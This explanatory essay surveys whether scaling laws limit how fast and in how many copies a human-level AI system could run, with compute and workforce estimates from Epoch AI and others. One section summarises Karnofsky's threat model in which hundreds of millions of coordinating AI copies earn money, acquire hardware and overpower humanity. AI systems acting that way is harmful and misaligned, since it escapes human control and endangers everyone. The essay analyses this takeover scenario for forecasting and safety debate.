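# Whether scaling laws limit the speed and number of copies of a human-level AI system

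## What speed, copies and scaling laws mean here

Unlike a skilled human, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that did cognitive work equally well could be copied and sped up. The finished system is a file, so its owner could run many copies at once on many computers, or run a copy on faster hardware so that it completed the same steps in less time. If one such system equalled one good engineer, a thousand copies, or a single copy running a thousand times faster, might be able to do something that no group of humans could. The "scaling laws" of AI describe how results improve as resources grow, and the improvement is often very slow. Whether this limits what the copies or the faster system could do depends on which resource grows and which result is measured.

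In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train such a system could later run millions of instances of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world, or the software the system works with, may respond too slowly for it to use all that speed.

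A system running at a thousand times human speed would do a calendar year of thinking in under nine hours, which no human can do. A thousand copies running at human speed, however, seem comparable to a company with a thousand employees, and many such companies exist. Copies would amount to something new only if they far outnumbered any human workforce or worked together better than people do.

### Bostrom's three routes

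The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms that a greater-than-human intellect might take. EA Forum's glossary entry *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as an intellect that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Its entry on collective superintelligence describes a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. *Quality superintelligence*, also from EA Forum, describes a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

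*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on a chapter of the book *Superintelligence*, compares speed with numbers on the small task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Extra people help when a task can be split into parts done at the same time, but they have to spend effort communicating, and no single worker gets faster. The post concludes that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can, at least as well. A possible exception is the variety of knowledge and approaches within a group, though one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

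In the earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom declined to count existing groups as superintelligent. He conceded that companies and the scientific community do things no individual can, but said that in many fields they perform much worse than one brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Outdoing every human group at some large task is therefore a lower standard than superintelligence in his older sense. A million copies might meet it and still do poorly at anything that needs one quick, coherent answer.

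The question of speed and copies concerns the first two of Bostrom's routes. The third, a better mind, matters here mainly because it competes for the same computers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that if a developer makes a system more capable by letting it do a hundred times as much computation on each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion. This competition may not last, because according to Bostrom each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast or numerous workforce, for example, could spend its time building a better mind.

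### Tokens, parameters and compute

The question arises today because of language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or a little over 0.7 words per token. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second.

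Two rules of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues connect these quantities. To process one token, a model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. To learn from one token it needs about 6 per parameter: the same 2, and roughly twice as much again to work out how each parameter should change. (Both rules leave out the cost of relating a token to the text before it, which was small in the models they studied and grows with the length of the text.)

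Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is its training compute, the arithmetic done once to create it. Its inference compute, the arithmetic done each time it runs, is 2 billion FLOP per token, so a reply of 1,500 tokens (about 1,100 words) takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. The training compute would be enough to produce 40 million such replies. Because of this ratio, a developer who owns enough hardware to train a model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends.

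Running a second copy of the small model requires no new training, but it does require another 2 billion FLOP for each token the copy generates. With enough chips, the two copies can run in parallel. Speeding up a single copy is harder, because each token depends on the ones before it and the copy must generate them one at a time. A copy's serial speed is the rate at which it generates these tokens, and doubling the number of chips does not automatically double that rate.

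### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to measurements, that relates a result to an input. The best-known examples come from the 2020 work of Kaplan and colleagues. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text outside its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. When neither data nor training time was a limit, each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95. A relation like this, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the result by another fixed factor, is called a power law.

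*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the general form with a floor under it:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the input (parameters, data or compute), L is the loss, and A is a constant. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest shrinks as C grows. For language models α is small, so even very large increases in compute reduce the loss only modestly. The book treats the formula as a local description of experiments, not a universal theorem, because different ranges can have different slopes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the relation, though weak, mattered so much because it held over many orders of magnitude, which let a developer predict the loss of an expensive model from a series of cheap ones.

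Results can also grow in other ways. In the made-up example below, a score starts at 20 and the input grows tenfold three times.

| Shape of the curve | Effect of each tenfold increase | Input × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | doubles the score | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Logarithm | adds 20 to the score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Curve with a ceiling at 100 | halves the distance to 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

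After one tenfold step, the power law and the logarithm are indistinguishable, and the curve that will eventually level off is ahead of both, so measurements over a short range are poor evidence of which shape applies. A power law can also be very flat. For loss, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value by a factor below one. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* reports that, on the 2020 fit, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. Over three such increases, a loss of 100 would fall to 89, then 79, then 71.

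Power laws and logarithmic returns are easy to confuse on charts because both can appear as straight lines. A power law is straight when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A logarithmic return, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount to the result, is straight when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that a steady climb on this second kind of chart looks better than it is, because the input has to grow exponentially to keep the gains constant.

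### Curves that measure different things

People use the phrase "scaling law" for at least three relations, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The 2020 scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the amounts of data and compute used to train it. People who say "the scaling laws" without qualification usually mean these.

Inference curves plot a trained model's success on a set of tasks against the effort it puts into them, either by thinking longer before answering or by making repeated attempts. Forethought describes an example of each. In a chart OpenAI published in 2024, the accuracy of its reasoning model o1 in a school mathematics competition rose in a nearly straight line against thinking time on a logarithmic axis. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, ran models up to thousands of times on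 the same problems and kept the best solution. The share of problems solved typically rose from about 20% to about 80% in a roughly straight line, again on a logarithmic axis, then had to level off because it could not exceed 100%.

Workforce curves plot the joint output of a group of workers, human or artificial, against the number of workers. They bear most directly on copies and are the hardest to measure. *Superintelligence 5* asks how much more intelligent human organisations become as they add people, and reports finding little that answers the question. In the discussion below the post, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed how science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The commenter had not posted the underlying data, and the claimed decline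 would fit either explanation, because a historical series mixes the effect of more workers with the effect of harder problems.

Training curves do not include the number of running copies. The variables Kaplan and colleagues use are parameters, tokens, compute, batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) and number of training steps, all of which describe how a single model was made. A thousand copies of that model have the same parameters and therefore the same loss on the same text as one copy, but they can answer a thousand different questions while one copy answers one. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, but this is no reason to think that doubling the copies raises output by only 5%. Training curves do bear on copies indirectly. They help estimate the compute needed for a better model, which uses chips that could otherwise run more copies. A model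 with more parameters also takes more compute to run, so the same chips can run fewer copies of it.

An inference curve covers repeated sampling, in which, for example, a thousand copies attempt the same problem independently and only the best attempt is kept. It doesn't cover work where each copy builds a different part of one product.

### Three senses of "limit"

A claim that scaling laws limit AI can mean that performance has a ceiling, however much input is added. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, and training cannot push a model's loss below a certain minimum. *First principles on AI scaling*, by the blogger dynomight, explains that even a perfect model could not predict the next word every time, because language is not deterministic. Adding copies can also reach a ceiling. Ten thousand copies looking up the same fact achieve no more than the fastest one would alone.

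It can also mean a falling return, where each further unit of input adds less than the one before. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates that halving the loss on the 2020 curve took about a million times the compute. Even so, a falling return does not set a maximum, because the power law and the logarithm in the table never stop rising. The essay adds that a small technical gain can have a large practical value, so even returns this poor may justify the compute.

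The limit may instead be a cost that nobody will pay. Dynomight estimated in 2023 that pushing a language model's avoidable error close to zero with current technology would cost more than the world's yearly economic output, and expected developers to stop when the next improvement was no longer worth its price. Such a limit can move quickly. OpenAI's o3 model, in its most expensive setting, scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people, at about $3,000 a task, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Forethought guessed in January 2025 that it would take years, though fewer than six, for a system to beat that score at a human price. Little more than a year later, in 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 98% by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task.

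### What "human-level" covers

A human-level system is an AI system that matches a skilled human professional on cognitive work. The definition leaves open whether it must match the professional on all such work or only most of it, and the difference is large for a population of copies.

AI Impacts (2014), a forecasting project, distinguishes a machine that is at least as good as a human at every skill from one that is competitive with humans overall but far better at some skills and worse at others. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that a machine meeting the stricter definition would look strongly superhuman from the day it appeared. Machine skills improve at different rates, so many will be far past the human level by the time the last one reaches it.

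AI models measured so far have uneven abilities. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues scored models on ten equally weighted abilities, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. A February 2026 press release from AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, still described performance as "jagged", with gold-medal mathematics alongside failures on some seemingly simple tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes charting performance across ten mental faculties, which would distinguish a system that falls below the median person on some faculties from one that exceeds the median on all ten. Even a system above the median on all ten would match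 only half of the people in the comparison, which is a lower standard than matching a skilled professional.

Gaps in a system's abilities matter more when many copies work together than when one works alone. People with uneven talents can cover for one another, but copies of one model share its parameters, so the others generally cannot do what one copy cannot, and that part of the work has to wait for a human. More copies can take on every part of a project if the system handles every cognitive task, but if it handles only nine tasks in ten, they do not speed up the tenth.

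"Human-level" is also ambiguous about cost. AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that does human work at any price from one that does it for a human wage. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 used a stricter condition, that machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forethought argues in its essay on governance that the first human-level systems may cost more than a human wage if they depend on long and expensive thinking. A machine that did one employee's job for ten billion dollars a year would prove that the job can be automated, but running a thousand copies would be too expensive.

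## The main answers and the case for each

Published answers fall into three groups. Some writers hold that copying or speeding up a human-level system would let it outdo any group of people. Others hold that each increase in computing power adds too little for that. A third group accepts that copies and speed would add a great deal, but expects the limit to come from something scaling laws don't describe, such as steps that must happen in order.

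### Copies and speed are enough

The case for copies and speed runs as follows.

1. Creating a human-level system takes far more compute than running it, so whoever creates one can run a very large number of copies.
2. The work of the copies adds up, roughly in proportion to the compute that runs them.
3. Human thought goes at the pace of neurons. Chips switch much faster, and nothing obliges a machine to think at a human pace.
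4. Therefore a system no more intelligent than a person could do more than any group of people, through numbers, speed or both.

In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity through the number of copies alone. He assumes a system that is not much more intelligent than people but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, which covers all cognitive work. By his estimate, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for a year, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to fit more copies onto it. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

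Karnofsky's conclusion that the copies could overpower humanity also requires them to work together, which he assumes for the sake of argument. He says only that they would have many options for doing so, such as emailing each other.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt extended the argument to speed in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), a forecast of large language models in 2030. His median guess was that a model would work five times as fast as a person and that its developer could use it to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. Because copies of the model share the same parameters, the developer could also merge what each one learns into all of them, which is impossible with human colleagues. A million copies learning in parallel would gather about 2,500 human years of experience in a day.

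Steinhardt expected the system to be superhuman at coding and mathematics but worse than people at some other things, so he called it a "sped-up worker" and not a sped-up human. Its copies would still have to collect data from the world, only as fast as real-world processes allow. He also guessed that a copy would work for only several human-equivalent days before it got stuck and needed a person to redirect it. The system would therefore most change work that uses its strengths, needs little outside data and has results that can be checked automatically. Mathematics fits well because a proof is either valid or not. The United States has only about 3,000 mathematicians, and Steinhardt thought the copies could produce ten times the profession's yearly output every few days.

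Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the system only has to do AI research, which people already do entirely on computers. A leading company, which now employs a few hundred researchers, might then run the equivalent of 100 million, soon at 10 to 100 times human speed. He inferred that about a million times more research effort would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold, fitting a decade of it into a year.

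Much of his case depends on the gap between those two figures, because the gap lets his argument hold even if returns to research effort are very poor. If progress followed a power law in research effort, getting a tenfold gain from a millionfold increase would require an exponent of just one sixth, which means each doubling of effort would speed up progress by about 12%.

The objection Aschenbrenner took most seriously is that researchers need computers for their experiments, and a hundred million researchers would have no more computers to share than a few hundred do. He answered that they could get at least ten times as much out of the same machines, for instance by spending the equivalent of a month checking an experiment before running it, or by testing ideas on small models first. Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. He replied that research effort has never had to grow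 anything like a millionfold to keep progress steady, and that it would be a strange coincidence if such a large increase were exactly enough to do so.

A friend of his, James Bradbury, asked why the tens of thousands of academics who work on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. Academics have far less compute than the companies do, so their example could mean that more researchers add little, or only that they add little without more compute.

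The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gives the fullest defence of speed on its own. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), Gwern argues that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and that AI systems may end up much faster than people without being much more intelligent. Speed can also substitute for intelligence. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors without any insight into its opponent, because it detects the opponent's throw and responds in time. The advantage is largest in contests, where being slightly faster may be enough. For example, a trader who is a nanosecond ahead may win most of the trades. Gwern grants that speed can become a poor substitute at the extremes, since a somewhat smarter controller can make up for being much slower.

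### The reversal argument

All of these forecasts assume that more or faster workers would get more done. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, defend that assumption in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They suggest that if today's AI researchers were ten times fewer, or ten times slower, progress would probably slow dramatically. A large increase in their number or speed could therefore plausibly produce a large acceleration.

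Having slightly fewer researchers than now would make a big difference, so it would be odd if having slightly more made none. Anyone who thinks extra researchers would be useless would need to explain why the benefit stops at the present number.

How much this implies about larger numbers depends on the shape of the curve. In the made-up figures below, today's workforce makes 100 units of progress a year.

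| How progress depends on the number of researchers | A tenth as many | Today | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| Levels off at twice today's rate | 18 | 100 | 182 |

Progress falls by at least two-thirds on every curve when the number of researchers is cut to a tenth, so all the curves fit the observation the argument starts from. With ten times as many researchers, the gain ranges from tenfold to less than double. A curve that levels off could arise if researchers and computers are roughly in balance today. Many computers would then stand idle if most of the researchers left, and researchers would have to wait for computers if many more joined. Faster thinking is limited in the same way, since researchers who think ten times faster still wait for experiments that run at the old pace.

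Chan and colleagues do not claim that the reversal settles the question. They list four obstacles that could offset the gains: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time, such as a three-month training run. They describe the evidence that automation could overcome these obstacles as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They also say that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not substitute for one genius, so the number of workers may be a poor measure of their combined ability.

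### Returns fall too fast

The opposing case starts from what additional computing has bought so far.

1. Speed lets a system finish sooner, but it does not let it do things it could not do before.
2. Each further increase in compute adds less ability than the last, because the easy gains come first.
3. Every copy needs costly hardware, so nobody can multiply copies at will.
4. The problems that remain get harder, in some cases faster than computers can improve.
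5. Therefore a human-level system that runs faster, or in more copies, would not soon pull far ahead of people.

Most of this comes from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argued against the idea of a "singularity", in which a machine becomes intelligent enough to redesign itself and its intelligence then grows exponentially. This is a more dramatic idea than an AI system running faster or in many copies. Walsh expected AI to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that this exponential growth would follow.

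Walsh answers the argument about fast chips with the writer Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them. The example is consistent with Gwern's robot hand, which becomes unbeatable at rock-paper-scissors through speed because it can already play the game, whereas the dog cannot play chess at any speed. Speed would therefore help a human-level system with tasks that people can do given enough time, but not with tasks beyond anyone's reach.

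Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is partly arithmetical. Suppose a system with an ability of 100 improves itself by 50 points, then by 25, then by 12.5, with each gain half the one before. It can improve forever without passing 200. Steady improvement also does not guarantee steady results, because the problems may get harder too. For some problems, the amount of work doubles with every item added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Walsh grants that rules of thumb often give good answers where exact methods fail, but he expects that even a superhuman system will be unable to solve some classes of problem.

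Walsh also questions why human level should be a turning point. Human ability covers a wide range, and it is unclear whether the runaway is supposed to begin at the average person or at the most intelligent one who ever lived. Another objection, which he considers one of the strongest, is that doing a task well is different from getting better at improving oneself. People learn particular skills far more easily than they learn to learn. He added in 2016 that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech and objects, but that this had not improved deep learning itself. Those improvements had all come from human effort.

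AI systems have since taken on much of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only part of finding a better learning algorithm, so the figure weakens Walsh's example but doesn't refute the distinction behind it.

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), Boaz Barak argues that cost could limit the number of copies of an AI system, though people often assume they can clone one as many times as they like. He writes that models at the time needed dozens of GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI, just to store their parameters. He estimates that a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost between $100 and $1,000 for each hour of human work it replaced. At the lower price, 100 million copies would cost $10 billion an hour,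 or nearly $90 trillion a year if they ran around the clock, not far below the world's annual economic output.

Barak's figures used 2022 prices and hardware, which date quickly. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better hardware accounts for some of that fall and better software for much of the rest. Barak's basic point still holds because copies still need chips, but a large drop in price greatly increases how many copies someone can afford.

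Barak also disputed the idea that a machine at the level of a sixth-grader would become a virtual Einstein within a year. Performance often rises with the logarithm of a model's size, so he thought the machine would more likely become a virtual seventh-grader. His evidence included BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models scored from 0 to 100. On one group of its tasks, a model with ten times the parameters scored about 4 points higher. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 would take fifteen tenfold increases in parameters. Barak noted that Google's largest model at the time was improving faster than this. But a model 100 times larger also needs about 100 times as much training text, so training it takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

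Barak's school years, like the training curves, describe a single model, not the joint output of its copies. They imply a limit on what the copies can do together only if the plan depends on a better model than the copies, or if no amount of sixth-grade work can produce the result.

Another weakness of forecasts that extend past trends is that no law comparable to the training curves predicts which new abilities a larger model will have. Technological trends can also stop with little sign in the earlier data of where they will end. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s and processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, in both cases largely because more speed was no longer worthwhile.

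### The limits come from elsewhere

A third answer accepts much of what the enthusiasts say about copies and speed, but denies that the gains continue without limit.

1. More copies and more speed would both get more work done.
2. Some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and extra copies cannot shorten that sequence.
3. Each step takes some time, because hardware has a finite speed and the physical world responds at its own pace.
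4. A system may be unable to do some tasks, and those tasks hold up the rest.
5. Therefore the slowest remaining steps limit what copies and speed can achieve, even if the scaling curves for data and compute continue.

Nobody has defended this exact argument, but several authors supply parts of it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* presents work by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the usual model of AI improving AI also includes a limit on how far researchers can divide up their work. Chan and colleagues expect some such limit because people have to solve some problems in sequence and physical hardware can only operate so fast. Taken literally, the standard equations wrongly imply that infinite labour would bring infinite progress in a finite time.

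Time also matters when AI systems build their own successors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that progress cannot become infinitely fast unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Several recent models describe AI research that reduces the computing power needed to run AI, so that the same chips support more and more AI workers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the amount of work grows even if each worker becomes no more intelligent.

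Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The share can matter more than the productivity. Suppose AI does 70% of a project, a figure Aschenbrenner uses when discussing this problem, and finishes its part instantly. If people must do the other 30% as before, and the two parts cannot overlap, the whole project goes only 3.3 times faster. Adding more copies of the AI would not change that. The remaining 30% might be a clinical trial rather than intellectually demanding work. Amodei has this kind of delay in mind when he says the physical world may hold back a fast system.

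This answer differs from the enthusiasts' partly in degree. Aschenbrenner and Steinhardt both list bottlenecks but still expect a very large gain. Ord's limit rules out infinitely fast progress but permits faster-than-exponential growth. The sceptics about returns are concerned with a different problem. A better training method would improve the returns that worry Barak, but it would not shorten a clinical trial.

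### Where the answers part

Seven questions separate the positions, and several of them turn on quantities that people can measure or at least estimate.

1. **How many copies can the available hardware run?** Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner arrive at a hundred million or more, a number that would have been unaffordable at Barak's 2022 prices.

2. **How fast can one copy run?** Gwern would not be surprised if a program that takes a fast system 1.5 seconds to write could one day take 10 milliseconds. The physical speed of the hardware must stop the gains somewhere.

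3. **Do training curves allow a system to go far beyond human level?** For the same kind of progress, Barak imagines moving up one school grade in a year and Aschenbrenner a leap from preschooler to bright high-school student.

4. **How much do longer thinking and repeated attempts add?** A fast system gains most if it can turn extra thinking into better answers. Walsh's dog cannot.

5. **How much do many copies gain by working together?** Karnofsky stipulates that they coordinate, while the bound that Epoch AI describes concerns how far anyone can divide research at all.

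6. **Can copies increase their own number by research?** Aschenbrenner expects gains that feed on themselves. Walsh expects each round to bring less than the last, and Ord asks how short a round can become.

7. **How far do experiments and unautomated tasks hold back extra copies?** Aschenbrenner thinks a tenfold acceleration would survive both. For Jones the answer varies from one field of research to another.

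## How many copies the available hardware can run

The number of copies a developer can run at once equals the compute it has for running models divided by the compute one copy needs. Both quantities are uncertain, and published estimates range from about 100,000 workers to several hundred million. Most estimates cover only tasks that current models can already do. They would hold for a system that did all of a skilled professional's work only if that system needed about as much compute to run as today's models.

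### What the training budget buys

By the rules of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating one token with it takes about 2N. The number of tokens that the training compute could generate is therefore

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The parameters cancel because the compute needed per token, for both training and running a model, grows in proportion to the model's size. A model's training compute could therefore generate about three times as much text as the model learned from, whatever its size. In the earlier example, 20 billion training tokens corresponded to 60 billion tokens of replies.

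The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, according to a study that year by the research group Epoch AI on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. Three times that is 45 trillion tokens of output. How much work this represents depends on how many tokens it takes to replace a day of human work. At 240,000 tokens, roughly what a person thinks in eight hours, the output amounts to 750,000 years of work at 250 days a year. At 4 million tokens, the middle of the range for GPT-5 on software tasks, it amounts to 45,000 years.

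These are totals, which the owner could use quickly or slowly. If training took 100 days, the same chips could in principle generate the 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days. While running, they would match the daily output of about 1.9 million people at the lower token count per person, or about 110,000 at the higher one. The real workforce would be smaller if the chips reached a lower share of their peak speed when generating text than when training.

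The total output, 3D, grows as the square root of training compute. Developers use training compute most efficiently when they increase the parameters and the training text in about equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute allows about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Because the total output depends only on the amount of text, it also grows about tenfold, but each token takes about ten times as much compute to generate.

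Under the training law, therefore, the more text a model needs, the more copies its training hardware can run afterwards. Running out of text would limit this effect. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, a little over 30 times as much as the largest training sets of the time. Training on 30 times as much text would take 900 times the compute and raise the total to about 22 million years of work at the lower token count, or 1.4 million at the higher one. If developers then made models larger without finding more text, the amount of work per training budget would stop growing, although each copy might be more capable.

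Developers can also choose to train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. Reaching a given performance then takes more training compute, but each copy takes less compute to run. Models now also learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the 6ND rule leaves out the compute that generates those attempts. With either practice, the compute used for training could run more copies than it could after ordinary training on text.

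### Counting a company's tokens

Another approach starts from all the hardware a developer uses to run models, since a developer usually owns or rents more chips than it used to train its latest model. In October 2025 Epoch AI used this approach to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and devoted about 44% of it to running models. This would supply roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day, assuming that chips generating text reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the hardware could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage, multiplying 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and adding a quarter for outside developers, which gave 20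 trillion. The two methods combined gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so the figure is at least plausible.

Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this number gives about 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks on which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had timed human programmers. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, matching a person's eight-hour day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

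Epoch AI combined both conversions into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and several hundred times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies, but less than 0.2% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. Seven million extra workers could transform a single field if they all did research in it, but they would be hard to notice if spread over the whole economy.

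Chan and colleagues used the same method in September 2026 to count AI researchers specifically. They assumed that OpenAI generates about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they gave a range of 2 million to 200 million.

Chan and colleagues take their figure for a day of research from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Those models were older and could not do everything a human researcher can, so the number of tokens they produced in the time allowed may be very different from the number a model would need to match a researcher's day. A better model might need fewer tokens because it makes fewer false starts, or more because it keeps working on problems the older ones abandoned.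 The tenfold margin allows for some of this uncertainty. Chan and colleagues state that their result also depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as today's.

### Counting brains

Some estimates are based on how much arithmetic a human brain does, rather than on tokens. A common figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, Epoch AI calculated, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only 70-fold. Part of that difference arises because the 100,000 brains run day and night, whereas the 7 million workers each put in an eight-hour day. With eight-hour days, the brain method gives over 300,000 workers, about a twentieth of 7 million.

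Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies also comes from the brain method. In a footnote to his post on Cold Takes, he assumes that a human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. His running figure is a tenth of the central estimate in the report he drew on, and using the central estimate would give about 30 million copies. But a copy that runs without a break for a year works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

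The 3D rule provides a check on Karnofsky's result. At the common ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a budget of 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model on 1.8 quadrillion tokens. The same compute could then generate 5.5 quadrillion tokens, which is about 90 million years of work at 240,000 tokens a day, or 5.5 million years at 4 million tokens a day. Both figures are well below his total, but either would be an enormous workforce. The training run would use five times as much compute as the largest run that Epoch AI's 2024 study judged likely to be feasible by 2030.

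### Why the estimates disagree

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, assumes that there are 6 million H200 AI chips (a close relative of the H100) worldwide and that 60% of them run models. A server with eight chips generates about 1,500 tokens a second after an allowance for idle time. If each digital worker generates 100 tokens a second, a server supports 15 workers, and the worldwide total is about 6.8 million.

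| Estimate | Hardware counted | Cost of one worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D rule, 15 trillion training tokens | The compute that trained one model | 240,000 or 4 million tokens a day | 750,000 or 45,000, for a year |
| Epoch AI, by tokens | OpenAI's chips for running models | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, by brains | The same | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | About 100,000 |
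| Chan and colleagues | The same | 50,000 to 5 million tokens a day | 2 million to 200 million |
| Cold Takes | The compute that trained one system | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | About 300 million, for a year |
| *How Many Digital Employees* | The world's chips for running models | 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |

The estimate depends most on how many tokens a day's work takes. If OpenAI generates 19 trillion tokens a day, the same chips could do the work of 380 million workers at the lowest figure in the table (50,000 tokens) or 2.4 million at the highest (8 million). The number also varies by task. GPT-5 translates a document using far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts, but it may use a million on an hour's worth of debugging. A single figure for the whole workforce is therefore an average across tasks, and nobody yet knows which tasks human-level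 systems would mostly do.

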